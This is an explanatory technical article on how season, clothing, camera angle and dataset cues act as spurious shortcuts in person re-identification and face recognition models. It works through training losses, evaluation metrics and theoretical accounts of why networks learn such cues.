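# Spurious domain shortcuts in recognition models: how season, clothing and camera angle break person re-identification and face recognition

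## Recognition models, nuisance factors and how failure is measured

A person recognition model is a neural network that compares pictures of people and estimates which show the same person. These models are mostly used for two tasks, person re-identification (re-ID) and face recognition. Re-ID finds more images of a given person in pictures from other cameras, usually using the whole body because surveillance cameras seldom capture a clear face. Face recognition uses only the face, and phones, passport gates and investigators searching photo databases rely on it.

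Pictures of people also contain details unrelated to identity, such as the effects of camera height and colour balance, a stretch of wall, the light at that hour or a winter coat. If these details correlate with identity in the training images, a model can learn to rely on them, and it then confuses people when that correlation no longer holds. A model may also perform poorly in a new place for other reasons, for instance because its training images were all sharp and the new ones are blurred. Telling these causes apart requires understanding how the models work and what the test scores measure.

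### Training on known people, matching unknown ones

Training usually starts out as ordinary classification. Developers collect many images of a fixed set of people and treat each person as a class, much as another network might have the classes "cat" and "dog". The network turns an image $x$ into an embedding $f(x)$, a list of numbers, often several hundred or a few thousand long. On top sits a classifier, which holds one list of weights $w_k$ for each training person $k$ and converts the embedding into probabilities:

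$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot f(x))}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot f(x))}$$

For an image $x$ of person $y$, the training loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p(y \mid x)$. The survey *Deep learning-based person re-identification methods* (2021) notes that re-ID researchers also call this the ID loss. With 751 people in the training set, the loss per image is about 6.6 if the network gives each person equal probability, and about 0.1 if it gives the right person 90%. Training changes the network's weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the average loss.

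The person an operator wants to find is almost certainly not among the 751 people used in training, so the classifier has no class for that person. After training, developers therefore discard the classifier and keep the layer before it, which outputs the embedding. *Cross-Modal Distillation for RGB-Depth Person Re-Identification* (2018) describes this step. The embedding can be computed for anyone, including people absent from training, and two images with a small distance between their embeddings are treated as likely to show the same person.

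This step assumes that the numbers that separate 751 known people will also separate strangers. The loss measures only whether the model gives the right training person a high probability. It doesn't depend on which part of the image the model used, which allows the problem described above.

Zheng, Yang and Hauptmann (2016), in *Person Re-identification*, place the task between image classification, where test images belong to the training classes, and image retrieval, where there is usually no training data. They also compared training ResNet-50 to classify images by identity with training it on pairs of images labelled only "same person" or "different people". On one benchmark, the classifier ranked the right person first in 72.5% of searches, against 60.1% for the network trained on pairs. They attribute the difference to pair labels using less of the available annotation than full identity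 labels.

Many systems now add a triplet loss, or use it alone. It takes an image $a$, another image $p$ of the same person and an image $n$ of somebody else, and equals $\max(0,\ d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m)$, where $d$ is the distance between embeddings and $m$ is a margin. The loss is zero only when $n$ is further from $a$ than $p$ is by at least $m$. It acts directly on distances, but it too uses only identity labels. Face recognition models are trained in much the same way, with modified versions of the softmax formula above and images of far more people.

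### A re-ID search worked by hand

In re-ID, the query is the image searched for, and the gallery is the collection searched. *Similarity Distribution based Membership Inference Attack on Person Re-identification* (2022) describes the search as simply sorting the gallery by similarity to the query.

Suppose the query shows Anna in a yellow raincoat, seen by camera 1, and the gallery holds five images, two of them of Anna. The model sorts them like this:

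| Rank | Gallery image | Distance | Right person? | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna, yellow raincoat, camera 2 | 0.31 | yes | 1/1 |
| 2 | Ben, yellow raincoat, camera 3 | 0.38 | no | 1/2 |
| 3 | Carla, green coat, camera 1 | 0.52 | no | 1/3 |
| 4 | Anna, grey jumper, camera 3 | 0.60 | yes | 2/4 |
| 5 | David, black coat, camera 2 | 0.77 | no | 2/5 |

Rank-1 is the share of queries whose top-ranked image shows the right person, so this query counts as a success. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the correct images, here (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. If Ben had come first and Anna's raincoat picture second, the query would count as a rank-1 failure and its average precision would be (1/2 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.5. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all queries.

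The two scores can differ widely because rank-1 ignores everything after the first place. In the table, a model gets full marks on rank-1 despite placing Ben in a yellow raincoat ahead of Anna in a grey jumper. *Person Re-Identification Meets Image Search* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2015) introduced mAP to the field for this reason, since a query in its dataset, Market-1501, has an average of 14.8 correct images from other cameras. The best single-query result on Market-1501 discussed in the 2016 survey by Zheng and colleagues was 65.9% rank-1 but only 39.6% mAP, so one correct image was often easier to find than the rest. The survey also cites a test in which making the gallery ten times larger cut rank-1 to about a tenth, so rank-1 depends on the gallery as well as the model.

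Anna walking past camera 1 produces a string of nearly identical frames, so matching one frame to the next would prove little. Evaluators therefore exclude gallery images that show the query's person from the query's camera. They keep images of other people from that camera, which is why Carla stays in the table. A model with camera bias, meaning that its embeddings group by camera rather than by person, scores worse under this rule because it ranks strangers from the query's camera above images of the right person from other cameras.

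The rule varies between papers. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) describes tests on the DukeMTMC dataset as having no camera restriction, but *Unsupervised and self-adaptative techniques for cross-domain person re-identification* (2021) applied the restriction there too. Scores computed with and without the restriction aren't comparable.

Five datasets recur in this literature:

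- Market-1501 has 32,668 images of 1,501 people from six cameras outside a campus supermarket at Tsinghua University, with 751 people for training and 750 for testing.
- DukeMTMC-reID has 36,411 images from eight cameras at Duke University, which took the data offline in 2019. Papers give it either 1,404 or 1,812 people, and *Learning Instance-level Spatial-Temporal Patterns for Person Re-identification* (2021) supplies the reason: 1,404 appear on several cameras and another 408 on only one.
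- MSMT17 is larger, with about 126,000 images of 4,101 people from 15 cameras, indoors and out.
- CUHK03 covers 1,467 people on a university campus, with two cameras.
- GRID comes from an underground station and is small: 1,275 images, 250 people, eight cameras.

### Face recognition and the threshold

Face recognition comes in two forms. One-to-one verification compares two photographs, for example to check a traveller's face against a passport. One-to-many search compares one photograph with a database, for example to find a person of interest. The US standards institute, NIST, runs the best-known tests of both, formerly called the Face Recognition Vendor Test and now the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation.

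Verification is a yes-or-no decision, so the operator sets a threshold on similarity. For example, four same-person pairs might have similarities of 0.91, 0.84, 0.72 and 0.55, and five different-person pairs 0.64, 0.52, 0.33, 0.21 and 0.10. At a threshold of 0.60, the system accepts one of the five different-person pairs, a false match rate of 20%, and rejects one of the four same-person pairs, a false non-match rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the false match rate to zero but raises the false non-match rate to 50%.

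NIST's Patrick Grother explained in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that a single percentage cannot describe accuracy, because reducing one type of error increases the other. Testers therefore fix one error rate and report the other. In March 2026, Biometric Update reported that one company's algorithm had a false non-match rate of 0.0108 on border photographs at a false match rate of 0.000001, meaning that it rejected about one same-person pair in 93 and accepted one pair of different people in a million.

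In a search, the chance of a false match grows with the size of the database. If the system compares the photograph separately with each of $N$ people, NIST gives the chance of at least one false match as $1 - (1 - \mathrm{FMR})^N$, where FMR is the false match rate. For small values this is close to $N \times \mathrm{FMR}$. At an FMR of one in a million, about 1% of searches produce a false match in a database of 10,000 people, and about 63% do in a database of a million. The formula doesn't hold for the significant minority of search algorithms that don't make separate comparisons.

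Because face recognition uses a threshold, it is also sensitive to uniform shifts in similarity, which do not affect re-ID scores. Suppose a dim camera makes all faces look more alike and adds 0.1 to every similarity in the example. The order of the pairs stays the same, so rank-1 and mAP do not change. But at the old threshold of 0.60, the false match rate doubles to 40% and the false non-match rate drops to zero.

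### Domains, shortcuts and two kinds of shift

A nuisance factor changes the image but not who is in it. *Joint Discriminative and Metric Embedding Learning for Person Re-Identification* (2022) states the usual aim, an embedding "as invariant as possible" to such factors. For faces, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists poor exposure, which affects dark and fair skin differently, and a camera whose height isn't adjusted for very tall or very short people, which photographs their faces at an angle.

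A domain is a set of images recorded under shared conditions, such as one dataset, one camera network or one season. *Domain Generalization for Person Re-identification*, a survey by Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), formally defines a domain as a set of images with identity labels, with no person belonging to two domains. Direct transfer means testing a model on a new dataset without further training. Domain generalisation means training a model on one or more domains so that it works on domains not used in training.

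Any difference between the training data and the data a model is used on is a distribution shift. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes shortcuts as solutions that work on data like the training data but fail under even minor shifts. In its face-image example, a well-known collection of celebrity photographs contains very few blond men, so a network trained on it to detect blond hair typically uses "man" as a sign of "not blond". The counterpart in recognition is a domain shortcut, a nuisance cue that predicts identity in the training data but not in another domain.

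The word "shift" can refer to two different changes. In the first, a nuisance factor takes values that were absent from training. For example, the training cameras were mounted at three metres and the new one is at ten, or nobody in the training set walked through snow. A model may fail here without having used any shortcut, because it had no chance to learn what shoulders look like from above. In the second, every value is familiar, but its link with identity has changed. For example, the same coats appear as in training, but they no longer indicate who is wearing them.

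*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy test that changes only the link between a shape's position and its label. A network must distinguish moons from stars, and the quarter of the picture containing the shape matches the correct answer in 90% of training pictures but only 50% of test pictures. Testing introduces no new shapes or positions, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the network relied on position.

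Real data usually mix the two kinds of change. Li and colleagues also train on tissue slides from three hospitals and test on slides from a fourth. The fourth hospital stains slides in its own way, which is a new value, and the staining quirks that helped at the first three may now mislead the model, which is a changed link. Moving a re-ID model to a new city mixes the two in the same way, so a drop in rank-1 after the move is not by itself evidence of a shortcut.

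In re-ID, the people in the test set do not appear in the training data, so a learned link between a coat and a particular training identity cannot carry over. A model can still carry over the rule that images with the same coat probably show the same person. How far that rule holds has to be checked in each domain.

### Clothing as identity or nuisance

Researchers disagree about whether models should use clothing because they have different kinds of search in mind. Metz, Hill and O'Toole (2025), in *Not All Starting Points Are Equal*, distinguish short-term re-ID, such as following someone through a train station, from long-term re-ID, which must recognise people on different occasions. In the station, clothing can help a model find the correct match, so a model that ignored it would lose useful evidence. The paper classes Market-1501 as short-term because people in it wear the same clothes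 across cameras. Most older benchmarks are also short-term, and *CHIRLA* (2025), which introduces a long-term dataset, says that their short recordings limit their use.

Research on long-term re-ID treats the same evidence as a nuisance. Xu and Zhu (2021), in *DeepChange*, call constant appearance a strong assumption that breaks once a search spans days, weeks or months. They recorded over 12 months in a place where temperatures ranged from −30°C to 35°C. Work on clothes-changing re-ID, in which the person wears different clothes in the query and in the images to be found, goes furthest. *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (2026) instructs a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to compare body shape, build, skin tone, gender and apparent age, and not to use clothing as primary evidence. The instructions still allow the model to consider fashion style when it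 is uncertain.

How strongly clothing indicates identity depends on the time between images. Suppose that within one hour a person is wearing the same outfit 98% of the time, and that two strangers are dressed alike 5% of the time. Matching outfits then favour "same person" by 0.98 / 0.05, or about 20 to 1, and different outfits count against it by nearly 50 to 1. Six months later, the chance of the same outfit may be 6%. Matching outfits then favour "same person" by only 1.2 to 1, and different outfits hardly count against it. A model that keeps the one-hour weights will rank strangers in similar coats too high and the right person too low. Clothing is a nuisance factor in both cases, but it becomes a misleading shortcut only in the second.

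The time span is an imperfect guide to whether someone has changed clothes. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Prompt Learning*, point out that a suspect may change within minutes to avoid being followed, and that an operator often can't know whether this has happened. They built a single model that takes a short text stating whether clothes have changed, and tested it with wrong text. On LTCC, a dataset of 152 people with between 2 and 14 outfits each, the wrong text lowered mAP from 74.2% to 69.1% when clothes had stayed the same, and from 26.3% to 24.5% when they had changed. Suppressing clothing cues therefore lowers accuracy in short-term search, as relying on them does in long-term search. Both drops probably understate the effect of clothing, since the text only adjusts how much weight the jointly trained model gives to clothing and doesn't remove the cue.

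## Theory: why training rewards domain cues and why they mislead elsewhere

Training determines how much weight a model gives to a coat, a wall or a colour cast. The loss depends only on how well the embedding identifies the correct person in the training set, so any cue that helps rule out other people lowers the loss, by an amount that information theory can quantify.

### What a cue is worth to the loss

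Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty. For $n$ equally likely possibilities it equals $\ln n$, in units called nats. If a classifier sees only a cue $c$, the lowest average cross-entropy it can reach is $H(y \mid c)$, the uncertainty about the person $y$ that remains after seeing $c$. By itself, then, the cue can take at most

$$I(y;c) = H(y) - H(y \mid c) = H(c) - H(c \mid y)$$

off the loss. This quantity is the mutual information between person and cue.

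Developers who want one model to work in many places often train it on several datasets together. Different teams recorded those datasets in different places, and the labels assign each person to exactly one dataset. Identity $y$ therefore determines the dataset $d$, so $H(d \mid y) = 0$ and $I(y;d) = H(d)$.

If two datasets contain 500 different people each, all equally frequent, a classifier that ignores the image gives each person a probability of 1/1000, and its loss is ln 1000, or 6.91. A classifier that can only tell the two datasets apart gives 1/500 to each person in the right one, and its loss is ln 500, or 6.21. The sharpness of the picture or the colour of the pavement is enough to tell them apart, so the loss falls by ln 2, about 0.69, without any information about anyone's body.

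Yang and Tian (2021), in *Domain-Class Correlation Decomposition for Generalizable Person Re-Identification*, trained on five datasets with 121,765 images of 18,530 people. Their image counts give a dataset entropy $H(d)$ of 1.48 nats. If everyone within a dataset had equally many images, the identity entropy $H(y)$ would be about 9.4 nats, so knowing the dataset would provide roughly 16% of the information needed to identify a person. Although that share is small, a model can probably infer the dataset from almost any patch of the image.

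Within one dataset the link is weaker, because most people pass several cameras. Suppose 100 people each appear equally often on two of four cameras, and each camera sees 50 of them. Knowing the camera lowers the loss from ln 100 (4.61) to ln 50 (3.91). If everyone appears equally often on all four, knowing the camera alone doesn't lower the loss. The date can lower the loss more than the camera does. If recording took ten days and ten different people came each day, knowing the date lowers the loss to ln 10 (2.30), and a model can pick up clues to the date from light, shadows and wet ground. Clothing can lower the loss even more. If the 100 people wear 50 distinguishable outfits, two people to an outfit, and nobody changes clothes, knowing the outfit lowers the loss to ln 2 (0.69).

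A cue that doesn't help identify people on its own can still help in combination with other cues. A camera with a yellow cast makes a white shirt look cream, so a model that recognises the camera can correct for the cast. In principle, the model can use camera information for this correction in its earlier layers and then remove it from the embedding, but the classification loss doesn't require it to be removed.

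How the triplet loss treats these cues depends on how developers draw the triplets. If the stranger $n$ comes from a different dataset than $a$ and $p$, the two images of the same person, a component that marks the dataset pushes $n$ away and lowers the loss. If all three images come from one dataset, that component cancels out. The loss can also penalize camera cues. When $a$ and $p$ come from different cameras and $n$ comes from the same camera as $a$, encoding the camera moves $p$ away from $a$ without moving $n$, which raises the loss. Training on people seen by several cameras therefore corrects some of the camera bias it might otherwise create. Dataset bias gets no such correction because no person appears in two datasets.

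### The limit on domain-free embeddings

Domain adversarial learning aims to produce an embedding that carries no information about which dataset an image came from. It adds a second network that predicts the dataset from the embedding, and trains the embedding network to make that prediction fail. Yang and Tian prove that in re-ID this aim conflicts with identifying the people in the training data.

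Let $z$ be the embedding. Perfect invariance means that $z$ gives no information about the dataset, so $H(d \mid z) = H(d)$. Perfect identification means that $z$ leaves no doubt about the person, so $H(y \mid z) = 0$. The theorem states that an embedding with perfect invariance has

$$H(y \mid z) \ge H(d).$$

The proof takes one line:

$$H(d \mid z) \;\le\; H(d, y \mid z) \;=\; H(y \mid z) + H(d \mid y, z) \;\le\; H(y \mid z) + H(d \mid y) \;=\; H(y \mid z).$$

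The first step holds because uncertainty about dataset and person together is at least as large as uncertainty about the dataset alone. The equality splits the joint uncertainty into two parts. The next step holds because also knowing $z$ cannot increase uncertainty on average. The last step uses $H(d \mid y) = 0$. Replacing $H(d \mid z)$ with $H(d)$ on the left gives the theorem.

In the example with two datasets of 500 people, a perfectly invariant embedding can at best narrow each image down to a pair of people, one from each dataset. Narrowing it down to one person would also reveal the dataset. The remaining uncertainty is ln 2, which equals $H(d)$. Yang and Tian write in their discussion that the information loss equals $H(d)$, but the proof gives only a lower bound.

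The bound is small. With four domains, $H(d)$ is at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, while identifying one of 3,000 equally frequent people takes ln 3000, or about 8 nats. An embedding that meets the bound would still narrow 3,000 candidates to four. For the five datasets that Yang and Tian used, the 1.48 nats correspond to between four and five candidates.

The theorem also concerns training labels, but the people an operator searches for have none. In a search on one new camera network, every gallery image comes from the same domain, so $H(d)$ is zero and the bound permits perfect identification. The embedding had to discard information about which training dataset a person belonged to, but that information doesn't help to tell apart two people on a new network.

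A weaker form of the argument still holds despite this objection. Suppose one dataset shows mostly students with backpacks and another mostly older commuters. The adversary can then predict the dataset from age and luggage, and to defeat it, the model has to weaken features that would also help tell new people apart elsewhere. How much this hurts recognition depends on the data, and the theorem doesn't quantify it. In Yang and Tian's own comparison, a plain adversarial loss left average rank-1 accuracy unchanged at 59.4%.

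The inequality $H(y \mid z) \ge H(d \mid z)$ holds for every embedding, invariant or not. If the embedding identifies the training people without error, $H(y \mid z)$ is zero, so $H(d \mid z)$ must also be zero and the dataset can always be recovered from the embedding. Recovering the dataset is therefore evidence of a shortcut only when the embeddings come from people the model has never seen.

### The same problem as a causal graph

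Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Domain Invariant Representations for Generalizable Person Re-Identification*, describe the problem with a causal graph. $S$ stands for identity-specific factors such as body shape and clothing, $V$ for domain-specific factors such as background, viewpoint and light, and $Y$ for the identity label. Arrows run from $S$ to $Y$, from $V$ to $S$ and from $V$ to $Y$. The arrow from $V$ to $S$ reflects how recording conditions alter appearance. For example, white clothes look yellowish in the GRID dataset and greenish in the PRID dataset.

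An ordinary classifier learns the probability of an identity given an appearance, which by the rules of probability is

$$P(Y \mid S) = \sum_v P(Y \mid S, v)\, P(v \mid S).$$

The authors want the model to learn what would follow if somebody set the appearance independently of the recording conditions. Causal theory writes this with a "do":

$$P(Y \mid do(S)) = \sum_v P(Y \mid S, v)\, P(v).$$

The formulas differ only in that $P(Y \mid S)$ weights each condition by how often it occurs with this appearance, while $P(Y \mid do(S))$ weights it by how often it occurs overall. Suppose half of all training pictures show sunlight, but 95% of those with a cream coat do. A person in the coat is Anna with probability 0.8 in sunlight and 0.2 in shade. Then $P(Y \mid S)$ is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77, while $P(Y \mid do(S))$ is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. The 0.77 is correct as long as cream coats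 go with sunlight, but too high for pictures in which they don't.

To compute the second formula, Zhang and colleagues have to assume that all values of $V$ are equally likely. They also assume that one network can extract $S$ and another $V$, so that joining the two outputs gives a valid combination of person and condition. They sample recording conditions from the training images because nobody can list them all.

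The formula also requires information about how each person looks under each condition. If $V$ includes the dataset itself, the training data never supply this, because nobody from CUHK03 appears in Market-1501. The model has to extrapolate, and the data provide no way to check the extrapolation. The paper acknowledges this gap indirectly when it describes the ideal dataset, which would show every pedestrian against every background and in every light.

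Their graph also places clothing among the identity-specific factors, so a model that followed it perfectly would ignore the camera and the light but still treat a winter coat as part of the person. For long-term search, clothing would have to move from $S$ to $V$, and the mathematics doesn't determine when to make that change.

Every method that looks for features common to several domains has a related problem. Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features*, describe "spurious invariant features", which stay the same across all the training domains but change in a new one. If every training dataset shows people in summer clothes, bare forearms look like a stable feature, and comparing those datasets won't reveal that sleeves cover forearms in winter. More domains would help, but Nguyen and colleagues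 call it impractical to collect labelled data from all possible ones.

One proposed method keeps the features that vary least within a class, on the assumption that true features vary less there than spurious ones. In short-term re-ID, the opposite may well be true. Over one afternoon, a person's coat stays the same while their posture and visible body outline change from frame to frame, so the method would favour the coat.

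### Why training takes the easy cue

Models sometimes use domain cues because better evidence isn't available. If a picture is too coarse to identify someone by body shape alone, the coat adds real information, and the classifier with the lowest loss on the training distribution has to use it. But networks also rely on weaker cues when stronger ones would be enough, and theorists have studied this in simplified settings.

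Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature alone. The simplest features separate the classes at a single cut-off. A feature whose values alternate between the classes in five or seven bands is more complex because it needs several cut-offs.

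Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a network in small steps, each computed from a random batch of examples. A proof for networks with one hidden layer shows that when SGD trains on one simple and one three-band feature, both perfectly predictive, almost all the weight ends up on the simple one. The weight on the three-band feature hardly moves from its random starting value.

They then tested larger networks on images that stacked a handwritten digit with a photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy, and their predictions stayed the same when the experimenters shuffled the photographs among the images. The networks had learned nothing usable from the photographs, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on that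 task alone.

In a further test on artificial data, the simple feature was only 95% predictive, while each complex feature was perfect. The networks still relied only on the simple one and reached about 95% accuracy on test data. The same networks reached 100% when the simple feature was removed, so neither a lack of capacity nor a lack of data explains the result.

In re-ID, this would mean that a network relies on a colour cast or coat colour instead of body shape because averaging over pixels reveals the colour. This explanation assumes that spurious features are simple, which Shah and colleagues state as a hypothesis. The assumption is plausible for colour but less so for camera angle, which a network has to infer from perspective and proportions. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers show the effect on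 partly artificial images because there is no general and rigorous definition of a "feature". Without one, researchers also cannot say exactly how simple a clothing cue is.

#### The max-margin account

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) uses tasks that rule out these explanations. The true feature predicts the label perfectly, a linear classifier can use it, and the spurious cue is wrong on some training examples. Linear classifiers trained by gradient descent still relied on the cue, for two reasons.

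One reason is the geometry of the data. When a linear classifier is trained long enough on separable data, gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution, which is the classifier with the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In experiments, the weights needed to do this with true features alone grew larger as the number of examples increased, probably because larger samples contain more hard cases.

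Suppose the cue takes the values +1 and −1 and matches the label for most examples. The classifier can let the cue handle that majority and use the true features mainly for the few exceptions. Fewer examples need smaller weights, so this mixed solution is cheaper than using the true features for everything. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone divided by the size needed for the whole dataset. The weight $w_{sp}$ on the cue then satisfies

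$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{sp} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If $r$ is 0.04, the weight on the cue is at least 0.6. At a weight of 0.6, reversing the cue at test time can lower an example's score by 1.2, from 1 to −0.2, so the model misclassifies it. If the exceptions are as hard to fit as the whole dataset, $r$ is 1 and the upper bound is zero, so using the cue has no benefit.

The other reason is that training stops before the cue's early influence has faded. Early on, all examples have about the same loss, and each step moves the weights towards whatever agrees with the labels on average. If the cue matches the label in a share $p$ of examples, its weight grows in proportion to $2p - 1$, which is 0.8 for a 90% match. Later steps can undo this, but slowly. The cue's contribution relative to the true features shrinks like $1/\ln t$ after $t$ units of training time, so halving its value at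 $t$ = 1,000 takes until about $t$ = 1,000,000.

To isolate this second effect in real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset in which the cue was useless, then duplicated the images where it happened to match the label until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copies add no new information and don't change the geometry, yet networks trained on the enlarged set depended more on the cue. Surveillance data contain near-copies too, since a person who lingers in front of one camera produces a long run of similar frames. Training on all of them gives the link between that person and that camera's background more weight than the number of separate sightings would justify.

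#### What recent theory adds and disputes

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) follow a small nonlinear network through all of training. The true label is the XOR of two inputs, meaning it depends on whether they agree or differ, and no linear rule can compute it. A third input is a linear cue that matches the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of examples. They prove that the cue's weights grow exponentially fast from the start, while the weights for the true rule lag far behind early in training.

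Once the cue classifies most examples correctly, those examples contribute little to further learning. In a re-ID classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the correct person's score has a magnitude of one minus the probability the model assigns to that person, so it is 0.5 at a probability of 50% and 0.01 at 99%. Li and colleagues explain shortcuts in standard networks the same way in their work on generative classifiers: the loss flattens on the majority of examples and leaves little signal for learning anything better.

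LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that when $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows, accuracy on the exceptions tends to zero, even with enough data to learn the XOR rule if the cue were absent. In their simulations with more common exceptions, the network later learns the true rule in a separate group of neurons, but the cue's neurons remain. This suggests that dataset cues are harder for re-ID models to overcome than camera cues, because the link between a person and a dataset has no exceptions, while people who walk past several cameras supply many exceptions to any link with one camera. Even then, a model may learn to recognise bodies and remain sensitive to cameras.

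A simple condition for which feature comes first appears in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026). In its model, the network learns the spurious feature faster early in training if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c,$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and the true feature and $\alpha$ expresses how closely the cue follows the label. At $\alpha$ = 0.9, the cue has to be 1.25 times as strong as the true feature. A weak correlation can thus win if the cue is vivid enough, which fits the case of a brightly coloured coat.

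The number of images per person may matter too. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, studied object recognition with many images for some classes and few for others. Images of a rare class often share one setting, so the setting looks like a reliable cue. They compared maps of the image regions behind each decision with those of a model trained on balanced data, and found close agreement for common classes but much less for rare ones. Such maps are only indirect evidence of shortcuts, and the study did not involve re-ID. But of Yang and Tian's five training datasets, the one with the most people has 34,574 images of 11,934 people, or about three each, which leaves little room for variety.

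Theorists disagree about where the preference for easy cues comes from. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an argument that it comes from how networks turn weights into functions rather than from gradient descent, since even networks with random, untrained weights tend to compute simple functions. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) conclude in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the preference depends on the version of gradient descent. In their analysis, steps computed from the whole dataset favour the shortcut, while steps computed from small random batches favour the true feature.

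That seems to contradict LaBonte and Muthukumar, who prove that a shortcut dominates under batch training, but the two results rest on different assumptions. LaBonte and Muthukumar assume very large batches, which behave much like the whole dataset, and almost no exceptions to the cue. The game-theoretic analysis assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the shortcut and the true feature, so it skips the stage at which LaBonte and Muthukumar find that the true feature falls behind. In the game-theoretic paper's experiment with coloured digits, random noise in the images increased reliance on colour. Grainy surveillance footage might have a similar effect, because noise obscures outlines more than it changes the average colour of a coat.

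Barsbey and colleagues found that higher learning rates, meaning larger update steps, made networks less dependent on spurious cues across several datasets, including one of coloured digits where only 2.5% of training images broke the link between colour and digit. They attribute the effect to the large loss produced when a model confidently misclassifies images that break such a link. Li and colleagues changed the training objective, using generative classifiers that learn what images of each class look like, so learning one cue that separates the classes isn't enough. On a bird dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 79.4%, against 32.2% for a standard classifier. The method doesn't transfer directly to re-ID, because it needs a model of every class in advance and the people in a search weren't in the training data.

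More data is no simple cure either. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A rule costs a fixed number of bits to describe, plus some bits for each training label that it predicts imperfectly, and the learner picks the rule with the lowest total. The following figures are invented to show the effect:

| Rule | Bits to describe the rule | Extra bits per image | Cheapest when the number of images is |
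|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shortcut, such as coat colour | 100 | 0.5 | below 3,000 |
| Robust rule, such as body shape | 1,000 | 0.2 | 3,000 to 90,000 |
| Complex rule that first infers the recording conditions | 10,000 | 0.1 | above 90,000 |

With more training images, a model first stops relying on the crude shortcut. With more still, training rewards it for identifying which environment an image comes from and applying the rule that held there. This fails in an environment the model has never seen. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits with a misleading colour and a hidden watermark, and the networks switched features in the order it predicts. If the same holds for re-ID, ten times as many images from the same cameras could make a model more dependent on those cameras, while images from more places would favour the robust rule.

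These results come from linear classifiers, small networks, and images of digits and ordinary objects. They make it likely that re-ID models use domain cues and explain why good accuracy on familiar data wouldn't reveal it. They don't predict how strongly any particular re-ID model relies on those cues.

### From a cue to a wrong match

The harm that a retained cue does in a search follows from the way an embedding measures distance. Suppose one part of the embedding describes the person and another the camera, and $b$ is the weight of the camera part. The squared distance between two images is then

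$$D = \text{identity gap} + b^2 \times \text{camera gap}.$$

The query shows Anna on camera 1. The gallery contains an image of Anna on camera 2 and an image of a stranger on camera 1. Relative to the query, Anna's image has an identity gap of 0.04 and a camera gap of 1, while the stranger's has an identity gap of 0.36 and a camera gap of 0.

| Camera weight $b$ | Distance to Anna on camera 2 | Distance to the stranger on camera 1 | Ranked first |
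|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.36 | Anna |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.36 | Anna |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.36 | the stranger |

The ranking flips where $0.04 + b^2 = 0.36$, at a $b$ of about 0.57. Below that value, the embedding contains the camera cue, but the cue doesn't change the ranking in this search. A model can therefore contain camera information without making more mistakes, and whether a given amount does harm depends on the gallery. If the gallery also held a close lookalike on camera 1 with an identity gap of 0.06, a $b$ of 0.2 would be enough to rank the lookalike first, at 0.06, ahead of the correct match at 0.08.

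During training, the same component can look like an improvement. Suppose the second part of the embedding responds to colour cast, and the training images come from two datasets with different casts. Two images of one person share a cast, so their distance stays at 0.04. The distance to a stranger from the other dataset, with a cast gap of 1, grows from 0.36 to 1.00 as $b$ rises from 0 to 0.8. The margin therefore triples, from 0.32 to 0.96. In a new camera network where cast varies between cameras, the component responds to that variation too and pushes images of the same person apart.

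The standard re-ID test excludes images of the query person taken by the query's camera. Every correct image therefore loses some similarity to the query because it comes from a different camera, while wrong images from the query's camera don't. If all the gallery images came from a single other camera, each would lose the same amount and the ranking would depend on identity alone.

The same arithmetic applies if a clothing gap replaces the camera gap. Anna in a new coat ranks below a stranger in a coat like her old one as soon as the weight passes 0.57. If the season changes, so that the query shows Anna in a summer dress and everyone in the gallery wears a dark winter coat, the clothing gap is about the same for everyone and doesn't favour any stranger. The model then loses a cue that used to help, but the cue doesn't mislead it. Clothing does the most harm when some people have changed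 clothes and others happen to match the query.

Face recognition can also fail because of the threshold the operator sets. A condition cue does more harm here than the uniform shift in similarity described earlier, because it raises the similarity between different people photographed under the same conditions and lowers the similarity between photos of one person taken under different conditions.

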